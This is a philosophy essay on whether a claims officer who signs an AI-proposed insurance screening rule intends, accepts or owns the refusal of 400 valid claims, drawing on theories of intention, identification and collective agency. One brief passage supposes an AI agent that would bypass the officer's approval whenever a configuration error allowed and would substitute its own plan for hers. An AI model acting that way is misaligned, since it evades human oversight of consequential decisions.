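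Gilbert Harman rejects holistic decisions. He thinks a decision should be as simple as possible, covering only an end and the means to it, because people have limited mental resources. They can keep track of side effects through their beliefs instead. On his view, the officer decides to cut handling costs and merely believes that 400 people will lose money.

Rozeboom objects that a decision has to settle what the person was deliberating about. He imagines a father who cannot both pick up his child from school and get to a job interview. The father decides to go to the interview, but he finds the choice so uncomfortable that he never decides to leave the child at school and only predicts that he will not pick the child up. He has not fully settled what to do, because he has not settled whether to pick up his child.

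According to Rozeboom, people remain undecided because they are not yet willing to accept the drawbacks of any option. To decide, they have to become willing to accept the drawbacks they have considered, an attitude he compares to consent. Believing that a drawback will occur is not enough. Someone who discovers a serious drawback after making her decision now believes that her action has it, and the discovery may well make her undecided again. If believing in a drawback were enough to accept it, the discovery would not have this effect.

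This fits an approver's work well. An officer who says she approved the rule but never decided that anyone should lose money is in much the same position as the father. Her job was to decide whether the saving was worth the refusals. If she thought about the refusals and signed, she was willing to let them happen, even if she regretted them.

Bratman thinks people should choose between whole packages, because someone who considers the costs of an option one at a time may set each aside without asking what they amount to together. But he denies that choosing a package means intending everything in it. Strategic Bomber chooses a raid that will kill the children, yet he never has to work out how to kill them. Bratman explains this partly by people's policies about their own conduct. An officer might not intend the refusals she chooses because intending them would conflict with her policy of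 never trying to refuse a valid claim.

Rozeboom finds two gaps in this account. First, the officer could add up all the costs and simply believe they will occur, which would avoid the mistake Bratman warns about without requiring a holistic decision. Second, an officer with no policy about valid claims would have no reason to leave the refusals out of her intention. Oddly, she would intend them under Plan A while a more scrupulous colleague would not, even though the refusals are useless to both of them.

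Rozeboom's own solution starts from the claim that a person deliberating about an action has to think of it as serving some end. In his example, a woman considers asking her supervisor for the Fourth of July off to watch her son march in a parade. Her request might also distract the supervisor from her colleagues' poor performance, and she might welcome that, but it is not the end she has in mind. While deliberating, she already has a conditional intention to ask in order to watch the parade, provided she decides to ask. When she decides to ask, she knows the condition holds, and her intention becomes an ordinary one.

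The approver's decision covers everything important that she weighed, including any important side effects, but she usually intends only the action, its purpose and the means she has worked out. If she also intended the side effects, she would have to keep looking out for any further steps needed to bring them about, which would waste effort.

Under Plan A, the officer's conditional intention is to adopt the rule in order to save €400,000 a month, provided she decides to. When she signs, she decides to bear the refusals, but she intends only to adopt the rule and make the saving. This account explains how she can commit fully to a package without aiming at everything in it. It works less well for an officer who signs out of habit. She may only aim to clear her queue, and if she never weighed the refusals, she has not decided to bear them.

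Roughley instead thinks that someone who chooses a package intends the package as a whole, but need not intend each part separately. She aims at the part that gives her a reason to choose it and accepts the rest. His character Gill drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks a terrible hangover, which she accepts but doesn't aim at. On this view, the officer would have intended "the saving together with the refusals" without intending the refusals. Anyone who accuses her of intending what she signed should say whether they mean the whole package or the refusals themselves.

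### Adopting a plan that someone else wrote

The officer who reads the summary of Plan B does not know that the refusals produce the saving. She may well think of them as the drug manufacturer in *Plans and their Accomplishment* thinks of the few patients who will die from a vaccine's side effects. But the refusals are the means to the saving in the plan she puts into effect, which raises the question of whether she intends them.

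One argument that the officer intends the refusals is that people often adopt plans without knowing the details. A client who approves an architect's drawings intends the builders to follow them, including the many pages she has not studied. If the drawings include a steel beam that holds up the bathroom, it would be strange for her to call the beam a side effect of building the house. By signing, the officer likewise makes the proposal her plan. The proposal raises €400,000 by refusing valid claims, and she intends people to carry it out, so she intends the refusals as its means. The argument is also attractive in practice because, without it, executives could avoid intending harmful means by asking someone else to work out the plan and send them a short summary.

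But the argument uses "plan" in two senses. Bratman points out that a plan can be an abstract structure, which we may use to describe several people's states of mind, or one person's state of having a plan. The refusals are a means in the abstract structure of Plan B, but it does not follow that they are a means in the officer's own plan, which is much less detailed. The officer plans only to adopt the rule and save €400,000.

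The example of the client with the steel beam does not show that the officer intends the step by signing. Bratman describes a basketball player who intends to shoot a jump shot and knows that he has to stop on his left foot to do it. Because he is skilled, he may intend only to shoot, without also intending to stop on that foot. If someone can know that a step is necessary and still not intend it, it is hard to see why signing should make the officer intend a step that she does not know to be necessary.

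The argument that the officer intends only what she understands as a means begins with Bennett's idea that intentions depend on the beliefs that explain what a person does. The officer has no belief that refusing valid claims saves money, so no such belief can explain why she signed. She can honestly say that she would have been more likely to sign if she had expected no valid claims to fail. Plan B, however, would not have saved money if no valid claims had failed. The counterfactual test therefore gives different answers for the officer and the plan, and we want to know what the officer intended.

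A variation on the bombing case supports this. Roughley imagines a bomber who destroys a munitions depot and accepts that he will kill children nearby. The enemy surrenders only because of the children's deaths, so the deaths are the means by which he ends the war, even though they were never part of his plan. The officer's position is similar, except that a person or system did build the refusals into the plan as its means.

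A variation on a case in Di Nucci's *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* tests whether this exception matters. A pilot's superiors order her to bomb a munitions factory one day and to bomb civilians the next, to demoralize the enemy. They expect the same number of civilian deaths each time. In Di Nucci's version, the pilot knows the purpose of each raid. If she instead received only the coordinates and the expected number of deaths, she would have the same information on both days and might have exactly the same thoughts. If she intended the deaths on the second day but not the first, the difference in her intention would lie entirely in her superiors' minds, which is hard to believe.

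An officer can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose she knows that a typical claim is worth €1,000, multiplies that by the 400 refusals, and concludes that they account for the whole €400,000 saving. She signs because of that saving. Under Plan B she is right, and she intends the refusals as a means. Under Plan A she is wrong, because the withheld money goes into the compensation fund. But she still intends the refusals, since she would turn down a repair that stopped them and would look for more valid claims to refuse if the number fell. Her intentions therefore need not match the structure of the plan she signed.

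The two views give these answers for the four versions of the running case, leaving aside officers who guess how the saving works:

| What she signs | Does she foresee the refusals? | Does she intend them if adopting a plan carries its structure with it? | Does she intend them if she must understand them as a means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, read | Yes | No | No |
| Plan A, unread | No | No | No |
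| Plan B, read | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan B, unread | No | Yes | No |

The last row is a serious problem for the view that adopting a plan means adopting its structure. On that view, an officer can intend to refuse 400 valid claims without knowing that the rule will refuse any. A defender of the view could add that she must at least foresee the refusals, which would leave a "yes" only where Plan B is read. But then her intention depends partly on what she knows, and it is unclear why she must know that the refusals will happen but not that they produce the saving. The better answer is that the officer who reads the summary of Plan B foresees the refusals and is willing to bear them, but does not intend them.

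This answer does allow executives to avoid intending a plan's specific means by choosing not to learn how it works. Suppose the officer does not care about the means, and signs on the basis that the system may use whatever works. Bratman has a comparable case, in which someone shoots at a target without knowing whether it is target 1 or target 2, because the labels are on the back. He hits target 1, but what he does intentionally is hit one of the two. The officer similarly intends to use the rule's means, whatever they are, without intending refusals in particular. We can criticize her for giving the system such a broad permission without claiming that she had a more specific intention.

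Di Nucci points out that when two people have different beliefs about what causes what, we cannot rule out that one would have acted like the other if she had shared the other's beliefs. The officer who believes the refusals are a side effect might still have signed if she had known they were a means, and she might have been happy to use them that way. That would reflect badly on her, but it would not change what she intended when she signed.

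The officer's intention can change later. Suppose that after two months an engineer explains where the saving comes from and offers to stop the refusals. If the officer turns down the offer so that the insurer can keep the money, she intends the refusals from then on, although she had only foreseen the 800 that came before.

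## Whether approving the outcome made it the approver's own

An officer who foresaw the refusals without intending them might still have made them her own by approving them. Philosophers writing about addiction and free action have given the main accounts of how something becomes a person's own. They ask why some of a person's motives seem more truly hers than others, and they call the attitude that makes the difference "identification".

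### Frankfurt on wanting one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) compares addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. One, the unwilling addict, hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this last desire, about which desire to act on, a second-order volition. By forming it, the addict sides with one desire against the other, so it makes sense for him to say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own.

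Another addict doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton", someone with no second-order volitions. A wanton can reason very well about how to get what he wants, but he never considers whether he wants that desire to move him. A third addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He couldn't stop if he tried, but Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to.

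Suppose the officer signs Plan A because she wants to cut handling costs. On Frankfurt's account, her signature expresses a motive of her own if she also wants that desire to move her. If she signs out of fear of her manager and despises herself for it, she is more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, though her fear is presumably easier to resist.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that second-order volitions are only more desires. Adding them to a conflict gives the person more competing desires without explaining why any of them is her own, and she might not care which of her second-order desires wins either. Frankfurt had foreseen an endless series of higher-order desires, and had answered that a "decisive" commitment to one desire leaves no further question to ask. Watson finds this arbitrary, because stopping at one desire doesn't explain why it is hers.

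Frankfurt revised his account more than once. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, lists wholeheartedness and satisfaction among the ideas Frankfurt introduced to stop the regress, and doubts that they fully succeed. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compares a decisive commitment to finishing a piece of arithmetic. Someone could check a sum forever, but she can reasonably stop once she has no doubt about the answer, because she expects further checks to agree. Similarly, a person is wholehearted about a desire when she backs it without reservation. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he no longer requires a decision. She need only be satisfied with the desire, meaning that she has no inclination to change her condition, even if she doesn't think it the best she could be in.

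So by Frankfurt's 1987 standard the officer's signature would have to express a commitment without reservations, and by his 1992 standard it would only have to come from someone who is not restless about what moved her. An officer who signs Plan A and goes on feeling bad about the 400 claimants seems less wholehearted than a colleague who never thought about them, but it would be odd if her scruples made the decision less hers. In *In Defense of Ambivalence*, Feldman and Hazlett deny that wholeheartedness is an ideal, because being ambivalent is sometimes good for a person. An approver's ambivalence may be good for other people too, since an officer who still dislikes the refusals is more likely to welcome a repair. Frankfurt could reply that she may have made up her mind completely about the rule while wishing that it had no victims. That seems right, but it means that her feelings about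 the refusals may not match her commitment to the decision.

### Values, reasons and the agent's part

Watson's own account relies on the difference between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, but sees nothing good in the injury, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles she would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. She uses these values and her beliefs about the facts to judge what she should do, all things considered.

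The officer's signature would then have to express her judgment that she should adopt this rule. If she signs out of habit or fear, she still signs intentionally, but her signature may not express that judgment.

David Velleman objects that people can be estranged from their values as well as from their desires. His *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992) asks what a person contributes to an action beyond the beliefs and desires that cause it. He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper and they part in anger. He realizes only later that his grievances had already hardened into a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve had sharpened his replies. He might say that his resentment was speaking, not he. Velleman proposes that a person takes part in her action through her desire to act in accordance with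 reasons, which adds its force to whichever motive she sees most reason to act on. She can't step back from that desire and assess it, because assessing it would itself involve looking for reasons.

On this view, the officer takes full part in her decision only if she signs because she wants to do what she has reason to do. If annoyance with claimants leads her to sign and she doesn't notice its influence, she has not taken full part in the decision.

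*Agency and Alienation* rejects Velleman's question. If we describe an action as a chain of events inside someone's head, we will have trouble finding the person, because we have left her out. When a driver slams on her brakes, her action just is her bringing the car to a stop, so there is no further ingredient to look for. This is a good reason to say simply that the officer signed. But the driver may still be unwilling to stand behind what her braking caused, and the officer may be unwilling to stand behind the refusals.

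In *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (1996), Michael Bratman proposes that a person identifies with a desire when she decides to treat it as giving her a reason, and does treat it that way in her reasoning, plans and actions. On this account, the officer's signature under Plan A would have to express a decision to treat lower handling costs as a reason for adopting rules. This is easier to check than most claims about her attitudes. If a rule that saved as much and harmed no one came up in July and she showed no interest in it, we would have grounds to doubt that she had made that decision.

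### The decision, its outcome and its basis

"She approved it" could mean that she endorsed adopting the rule, the 400 refusals she expects from it, or the system's reasons for proposing it. She can endorse any of these without endorsing the others.

Watson describes two men who give up sex. The first thinks celibacy is the more fulfilling life for him, but also that he is giving up something good. The second believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil and that he loses nothing by frustrating them. Officers who sign Plan A can likewise all endorse the decision but weigh the refusals differently. One counts the refusals as a loss that the saving outweighs, and another gives them no weight. Only the third endorses the refusals, which she counts as a further advantage, perhaps because she thinks people who claim often should find another insurer.

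The approver could also endorse the refusals without endorsing the decision. Suppose the officer who wants to get rid of frequent claimants expects a court to strike down the rule, so she advises against it in writing and signs only because the board orders her to. She thinks the decision is a mistake, but she is glad about the refusals while they last.

Endorsing a decision is also separate from endorsing its basis. Suppose an engineer explains all of Plan B to the officer before she signs. She thinks keeping valid claimants' money is no reason to adopt any rule, but she approves this one because it would also settle the other 9,600 claims in two days instead of three weeks. She has endorsed the decision but rejected the system's reason for it. An officer considering Plan A might instead agree that lower handling costs are a good reason to change the rule, but turn the plan down because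 400 refusals are too many.

A signature alone records only the decision. If the insurer wants evidence of anything more, it has to ask the officer, for example by having her write down why she is approving the rule and what she thinks of the refusals. American courts treat an employee's decision and the basis for it separately when they ask whether a city's policymakers approved both.

In the original case, the officer who reads the summary of Plan B has never seen the plan's basis, so she can't endorse that basis. She can still endorse the decision and take any of the three attitudes to the refusals. If she finds the refusals regrettable but worth it, she has accepted them without endorsing them. This fits Rozeboom's account of decisions, because people can be willing to bear things they would never defend.

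### The indifferent signer

Suppose an officer has 40 proposals in her queue on a Friday afternoon and signs them all so she can go home. She has no wish to change the rule, the refusals or her way of working. If being satisfied only means having no inclination to change anything, she is satisfied, and she seems to have made the refusals her own by not caring about them.

This is hard to reconcile with what Frankfurt wrote in 1971. He described the wanton addict's attitude to his own motives as "mindless indifference", and said that when a wanton acts, he neither wants the desire that moves him to be his will nor wants it not to be. Not caring about her motives keeps the officer from owning them on the earlier account, but seems to be a way of owning them on the later one.

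Frankfurt has a reply, because in 1992 he adds that a person's lack of any wish to change has to come from understanding her own condition. Someone who has never considered what moves her is therefore not satisfied in his sense. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* similarly reads him as mainly concerned with how people avoid being passive about what they care about, and the Friday officer is about as passive as an approver can be.

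The reply doesn't deal with a more reflective colleague, who reads the figure of 400, asks herself whether she minds, finds that she doesn't, and sees no reason to become someone who would. She seems to count as satisfied even with Frankfurt's addition. But she is satisfied with her own state of mind, including her lack of concern for the claimants. It doesn't follow that she endorses the refusals, and a comparison with the willing addict suggests that she doesn't. He would do whatever he could to get his craving back if it faded, while she would be just as content if the rule refused nobody.

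On Watson's and Bratman's accounts, neither officer would own the refusals. The Friday officer has made no judgment about this rule. At most, she has judged that signing whatever the system proposes is the best use of her time, and she owns that policy. Her reason for signing is that the proposal was next in the queue. The reflective officer may well judge that the rule should be adopted, and she treats the saving as a reason for it, but she doesn't treat the refusals as a reason for or against anything.

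A person can endorse something in haste. Frankfurt allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake, and that some people act on the desires they want to act on without any forethought. If the Friday officer wants to be the kind of manager who backs the system, she endorses her deference, however little she has thought about it.

Indifference isn't endorsement, but it can still do wrong to someone. In Peter Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment*, the strength of people's indignation generally depends on how serious they think an injury is and on how far the offender's will is "identified with, or indifferent to, it". Keller has one complaint against an officer who wanted her claim refused and a different one against an officer who didn't care. The reflective officer's indifference is her own, and Keller can hold it against her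 even though the officer doesn't endorse the refusals. This is a problem only for someone who uses Frankfurt's account of how people own their motives to argue that they endorse what those motives lead to.

### Endorsing a plan that someone else produced

The discussion so far has applied these accounts to a problem they were not designed for. Frankfurt explains how a person can own a desire she already has, but the screening rule was never one of the officer's desires; the system produced it and sent it to her.

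Watson disagrees with Frankfurt and thinks that people usually identify with courses of action. They normally begin by asking what is most worth doing, not which of their desires they want to act on, and they often come to value an option they had never wanted before. On this account, if the officer judges the rule worth adopting, the decision is as much hers as any other she makes at work, whether she thought of the rule herself or got it from an AI system.

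This is a good reply about the decision, but it is less help with the basis, because the system's reasons for proposing a rule are not a course of action that she could choose. Frankfurt describes a closer case, in which someone admires another person so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves her, although he doesn't know what that is. An officer might have the same attitude to the system and say, "Whatever its reasons were, they're mine too." But Frankfurt points out that the admirer doesn't thereby acquire the other person's desire. Similarly, the officer's general wish to follow the system doesn't give her the thought that refusing valid claims is a good way to raise money. She couldn't use that thought in her planning, as Bratman's account requires, until someone told her about it.

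With a blanket endorsement like this, she has made only the deference her own. We can fairly criticize her for the endorsement, perhaps more severely than for misjudging one rule, since she has agreed in advance to reasons that could be terrible.

### Pleased bystanders and late approval

An executive at a rival insurer reads about the rule in a trade magazine. He thinks it is excellent, would adopt it himself, and believes the 400 claimants deserved to be refused. He endorses the outcome as fully as anyone does, but the refusals aren't his. If endorsement were enough to own an outcome, people could own events they had no part in by approving of them.

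Frankfurt's account avoids this result because it concerns motives that move the person who endorses them to act. The willing addict takes the drug himself. An approver who signs also acts, and if her signature puts the rule into effect, she is not a bystander, even if the rule would have taken effect after 30 days without her. Frankfurt imagines two people who each flick a switch at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light. He thinks each is fully responsible for the light going on, though neither is solely responsible. The officer has a weaker connection to the refusals if she leaves the proposal unsigned and is pleased when the 30 days run out, because she had no power to stop the rule and her pleasure did not help bring it about.

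Late approval raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the system applies the rule by mistake in June and the officer ratifies it in July. Even if she fully endorses the first 400 refusals, her attitude did not help produce them.

A defender of these accounts can answer that people can own something without having guided it. Suppose the man in Velleman's story later reflects on the quarrel and concludes that the friendship deserved to end. If he stands by the break and refuses to apologize, he can no longer disown it as the work of his resentment. But he still didn't know at the meeting that he was ending anything. The officer who keeps the rule can likewise stand by the June refusals, for example by declining to pay those claimants back. That gives them a new complaint against her, but it doesn't show what anyone intended in June.

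### Endorsement that somebody arranged

The design of an approval screen can lead an officer to endorse the proposal it presents. Suppose the system offers her three options. She can approve the proposed rule, which would refuse 400 valid claims, choose a rule that saves the same amount but would refuse 900, or make no change, which the screen describes as "forgo €400,000 a month". All the figures are accurate. Refusing 400 valid claims looks moderate next to refusing 900, and she approves the proposal with a clear conscience. She is satisfied with the rule and judges it the best thing to do, but largely because of the alternatives she was shown.

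Frankfurt answers that an attitude still counts, whatever its origin. He considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted, and thinks that the addict and the other person may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. On this view, whoever designed the screen shares the responsibility without reducing the officer's.

Watson notes that some desires temporarily colour a person's evaluations, so that she thinks something worthwhile only while she feels the desire, and is likely to regret its influence once she is calm. Drink can have the same effect, and perhaps a well-placed third option can too. The insurer could test for this by showing the officer the same facts a week later, without the 900-refusal option. If she still approves the rule, the judgment is one she holds, even if the layout prompted it. If she is appalled, her first approval was poor evidence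 of her values.

An officer who has seen all the facts can endorse what she has seen, perhaps weakly, even if the way they were arranged nudged her. But the summary of Plan B leaves out the connection between the refusals and the saving, so her approval, however wholehearted, doesn't endorse that connection. Frankfurt's claim that two people can be fully responsible for the same thing doesn't change this, because the addict in his example knows what he wants.

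### Why ownership does not amount to intention

By endorsing a decision, the officer can make it her own, and sometimes its outcome too, but that doesn't mean she intended it at the time. If she ratifies a month of refusals, she accepts them as hers even though she didn't intend them when they were made.

The hardest case for this conclusion is the officer who signs Plan A and counts the refusals as an advantage. She foresees them, causes them and is glad of them, which sounds a lot like intending them. Whether she does depends on how her gladness affected her decision. She may have signed only for the saving and regarded the refusals as a bonus, much as the woman in Rozeboom's parade example might welcome distracting her supervisor. But if she counted them in the rule's favour when comparing it with other rules, they were one of her reasons for choosing it, and by Kamm's test she intended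 them.

Bratman's account of identification comes closest to connecting approval with intention. Someone who treats refusing valid claims as a reason in her planning will look for rules that refuse them, and by then she intends to refuse them. But her planning makes this an intention, and an officer can approve of the refusals without having planned around them.

Her endorsement is still useful evidence about what she will do next. Watson points out that part of valuing something is being disposed to try to get it. If the officer says in June that the refusals are a good thing, we should expect her to resist the engineer's repair in July.

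## When one person's approval counts as the organization's intention

The officer who reads the summary foresees and accepts 400 refusals. Whether the insurer also foresees, accepts or intends them depends on which of her attitudes count as the insurer's. Some do not, such as a hope to be home by six. Some philosophers explain the connection through her role and its rules, and others through how people in a group combine their intentions.

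### Charts and policies

Peter French gave one of the best-known answers in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) and developed it in a 1984 book. He argued that a company has an internal decision structure with two parts. An organization chart shows who holds which position and who answers to whom, and recognition rules determine which decisions count as the company's own. Some of these rules are procedural, such as requiring approval from the level above, and the others are the company's basic policies. In French's view, when employees' acts go through this structure and fit the policies, the company has acted for its own reasons.

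A trainee who signed the screening rule would not commit the insurer to anything, because the chart gives trainees no authority over screening rules. The officer has that authority, so the harder question is whether the rule fits the insurer's policies. Suppose one policy is to cut handling costs and another is to pay valid claims. Under Plan A, the insurer adopts the rule to cut costs, and the refusals are errors by the standard of its other policy, so it doesn't intend them. Plan B directly breaches the policy of paying valid claims. The more clearly a plan violates a company's stated policy, the harder it is to call the plan the company's own, which is awkward because an insurer could then publish admirable policies and disown any plan that broke them.

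The best fix is to infer a company's policy from what it does. If managers have approved five rules like Plan B in two years and promoted the engineer who wrote them, refusing valid claims is the policy, even if the handbook has a different one. Organization charts should be checked against practice in the same way. A chart may assign the decision to the claims officer even though everyone at the company knows that she signs whatever the finance director wants.

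On this account, the officer's private reasons for signing don't become the insurer's reasons, even if she signs because she dislikes people who claim often. It also doesn't matter whether she read the summary, provided the procedure requires only a signature. But a procedure can require more, as the court in the Cigna case thought the patients' insurance plans did. If the insurer's rules require the officer to assess how each proposal affects valid claims, signing without reading the summary does not complete the procedure. The screening rule would then be in force even though the insurer had not decided to adopt it.

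### Acting through a proxy

When the US Senate ratifies a treaty, the United States enters into it. In *Proxy Agency*, Ludwig (2017) explains how an act by one person or body can count as something a larger group does. He starts with things that work only because people accept them. For example, a customer can pay for lunch with a piece of paper because she and the café both treat it as a $20 bill. Ludwig calls the paper's function as money a status function. When a person has the status, as a judge or senator does, he calls it a status role.

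His simplest example is a spokesperson. A group chooses her and gives her a message, and her audience recognizes that she is speaking for the group. When she delivers the message, the group has announced it. Her words could not have had that effect without the group's authorization. The claims officer has a similar role. When Ms Keller receives her refusal letter, she and the insurer treat it as the insurer's decision, so the insurer has refused her claim even if the officer has never heard of her.

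Many employees joined after the insurer created the officer's job, so they had no say in it. Ludwig answers that people who join an organization accept its arrangements, including ones they don't know about, just as someone can accept a contract without reading the fine print. He contrasts this with a court-appointed guardian who manages a child's money. The guardian acts in the child's name, but we don't say the child buys and sells assets.

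Unlike the simplest kind of spokesperson, the officer also has discretion. Ludwig argues that discretion limits what the group does intentionally. An investor who gives someone power of attorney over her portfolio counts as buying the shares that person picks, but she doesn't intentionally buy those particular shares. Similarly, a club may let its president hire staff, and the president may hire John Smith and Mary Jones. The members share an intention to hire staff, but not to hire Smith and Jones. Saying that the club hired those two intentionally can only mean that it intentionally hired staff, or that its president intentionally hired them.

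This means that the insurer intentionally screens claims and leaves the choice of rules to the officer. It intentionally refuses the 400 valid claims only in the sense that she does. On Bratman's account of side effects, she refuses them intentionally if she notices the figure and cares about it, and the insurer then does so through her. If she signs without reading, the insurer still refuses the claims, but not intentionally, unless someone else with authority knew about them.

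Proxies can authorize further proxies, but an AI system probably could not be one, even if the officer gave it standing authority to adopt certain rules. The proxies Ludwig describes accept their roles and exercise their own agency in them, and it is doubtful that the system accepts anything. His discussion of money suggests a better description. A coin counts as money because an official mint made it to an authorized pattern, and nobody has to approve each coin. A rule adopted under standing authority could likewise count as the insurer's because it is of the type the officer authorized. The insurer would then have adopted the rule without the system being its agent, though the insurer's intention, like the officer's, would cover only the type of rule.

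### Accepting an aim for everyone else

Raimo Tuomela's theory gives more weight to what the officer accepts in her job. In *Group beliefs*, Tuomela (1992) argues that a group holds a view when its members, or their representatives, jointly accept it while acting in the right positions. This commits all the members to accept and keep accepting the view. Tuomela calls the people who decide for the rest "operative members", and he gives a similar account of a group's aims.

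Tuomela's *Response to Michael Schmitz's paper* describes a group agent as a structure of positions, each with its own tasks and rights. People in these positions take on attitudes that belong to the role, much as an actor can follow a script and play a jealous husband without being jealous. If a member's private attitudes conflict with those of her role, the role's attitudes should take priority while she is acting as a member.

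Whether the officer privately hates or enjoys the refusals therefore doesn't matter here. If she reads the summary and approves the rule as claims officer, she accepts the saving as a target and the refusals as a drawback. The insurer then aims at the saving and expects the refusals as a side effect, just as she does. The same is true of the insurer if she cares about neither figure but accepts both in her role. An officer who signs without reading the summary is a harder case. She may have accepted the rule, but she can hardly have accepted a view about the refusals on everyone's behalf if she didn't know about them.

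One criticism is that such a theory doesn't give the insurer real attitudes. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Tuomela's *Social Ontology* calls his position unstable because he treats collective attitudes as irreducible but also denies that they exist as working states. Schmitz similarly objected that group agents are not real on this theory. Tuomela replied that only their mental features are fictitious, and that the groups are real because members act on the aims they attribute to the group and so make things happen. This answer seems reasonable, but it makes the insurer's aim depend on what people do after the officer signs. If no employee acts on the saving target, recording it in the minutes will not make it the insurer's aim.

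### Could the officer and the system share an intention?

The theories so far start from an organization with offices. Theories of shared intention start from two people doing something together. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, compares two companions walking down Fifth Avenue with a stranger who happens to be alongside them. All three keep a similar pace and avoid bumping into each other, but only the companions are walking together. He thinks the difference is that they share an intention, which he tries to build out of each person's own intentions. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, summarizes the version he published in 1993. Two people intend to do something together when:

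- each intends that the two of them do it;
- each intends that they do it because of both their intentions, and by way of sub-plans that mesh, meaning that the details of each person's plan are compatible with the other's;
- all of this is common knowledge between them.

A gangster who tells his victim they are going for a walk intends that the two of them walk. But he intends to force the victim along, so he doesn't intend the victim's own intention to be part of why they walk. *Massively Shared Agency* (Shapiro, 2011) uses two people cooking dinner to show why plans need to mesh. One plans to deglaze a pan with water, and the other secretly replaces the water with wine. They produce a dinner, but not in a way they both planned.

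To share in the activity of adopting the screening rule, the system would first have to intend something. On Bratman's theory, that requires a plan that continues to guide what the system does. A system that drafts one proposal and then stops has no such plan. An AI agent that pursues a savings target for weeks, revising its proposals as it goes, might have one. Bratman is writing about people, so applying his conditions to such an agent extends his view.

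The system would also have to aim to get the rule adopted through the officer's decision. If it would put the rule into effect without her whenever a configuration error allowed, her approval is only an obstacle it expects to get past. Their sub-plans would have to mesh as well. If the officer reads the summary of Plan B and plans to save money on handling, while the system plans to save it by refusing valid claims, the system has in effect substituted its plan for hers. An officer who has no plan for how to save the money avoids this conflict, but then she and the system share at most an intention to adopt the rule.

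Bratman limits his theory to small groups in which nobody has authority over anyone else. It covers two people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. It doesn't cover the officer and the system, because she can stop its proposals but it can't stop her decisions. They may still share an intention, because Bratman presents his conditions in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* as sufficient for a shared intention, not as necessary. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, which discusses a later version of the theory, argues that some of that version's conditions are inessential to shared intention in general.

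Even if the officer and the system shared an intention, that would not settle what the insurer intends. Bratman allows people to share an intention for different reasons, so sharing an intention to adopt the rule would not give the officer the system's reason for proposing it. He also doubts that two people acting together normally form a subject with its own intention. A subject needs a web of connected attitudes, and he thinks people who share one activity usually have too little else in common for that. An insurer may well have such a web, but it doesn't get one just because the officer and the system agree about a rule. Bratman has since developed a separate theory of institutions.

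### Several approvers who each see one part

Three people might have to sign Plan B. The operations manager sees that handling costs will stay the same. The claims officer sees that the rule will refuse 400 valid claims worth €1,000 each. The finance director sees a saving of €400,000 a month. If they shared this information, they could work out that the whole saving comes from refusing valid claims. But each signs a separate page, and none of them knows where the saving comes from.

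The people who sign off may share an intention to adopt the rule, if each intends that they adopt it through all three sign-offs, but they do not share an intention to raise money by refusing valid claims, because none of them intends that. Their combined information is also not common knowledge, because no one has all of it.

A chain of sign-offs may not produce even a shared intention to adopt the rule. The finance director, who signs last, might take the other two signatures as given and add hers. Bratman borrows Nicholas Bardsley's phrase "providing the finishing touch" for this. To share an intention with the other signers, she has to intend their contributions too, which normally means being disposed to help if they need it. If the operations manager couldn't get the figures she needed, a finance director who shared the intention would be inclined to find them for her. A finance director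 who regarded the operations manager's part as somebody else's problem would be more like the stranger on Fifth Avenue, who walks beside someone without sharing an intention to walk together.

### Intending together what nobody intends alone

Gilbert denies that a shared intention consists of personal intentions. In her main example, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. Early in the climb, each privately decides to go only part of the way. Before either has told the other, they meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go. Olive answers that they intend to hike to the top. Gilbert thinks this is true, even though neither now personally intends to go that far.

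On her account, people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body", which roughly means acting as far as possible like a single agent with that intention. In the basic case, each person openly expresses readiness to commit them all, and this is common knowledge. Afterwards, nobody can change or cancel the intention alone, and each owes it to the others to do what it requires. If Queenie and Rom intend to walk to the shops together and she announces halfway that she is going no further, Rom can object that she can't decide that on her own. He could not object in the same way if they just happened to be walking in the same direction.

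Someone could reply that Ned and Olive still have a commitment to each other to finish the climb, but no longer intend to. In an organization, though, other people may carry on a plan after those who adopted it have secretly given it up. Suppose a committee of two knowingly adopts Plan B, and the next day each member privately decides to let it lapse. Until one of them speaks up, the engineers will go on adjusting the rule to catch valid claims. It would be misleading to tell Keller that, because both members have changed their minds, the committee no longer intends her refusal.

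Gilbert mostly sets authority aside, but she notes that people in authority can get their position from an earlier joint commitment. If the insurer's staff are jointly committed to letting the officer decide, her sign-off could commit them all, whether or not she cared about the result. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, also allows that people who act together may have personal goals contrary to their collective one. However, if the officer signs without reading, she can openly commit the insurer to adopting whatever the system has proposed, but not to an aim that nobody has mentioned. The purpose of Plan B would therefore not be part of the commitment.

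This theory also gives a reason to doubt that the officer could share an intention with the system. If they shared one, she would normally need the system's agreement to change course, but her role exists so that she can reject a proposal without asking it. Gilbert does allow for special understandings, such as Rom agreeing before the walk that Queenie may stop whenever she likes, and the approval procedure might be one of these. Even then, sharing an intention would require the system to owe the officer its cooperation, and few people who get angry at their software think that it has broken an obligation to them.

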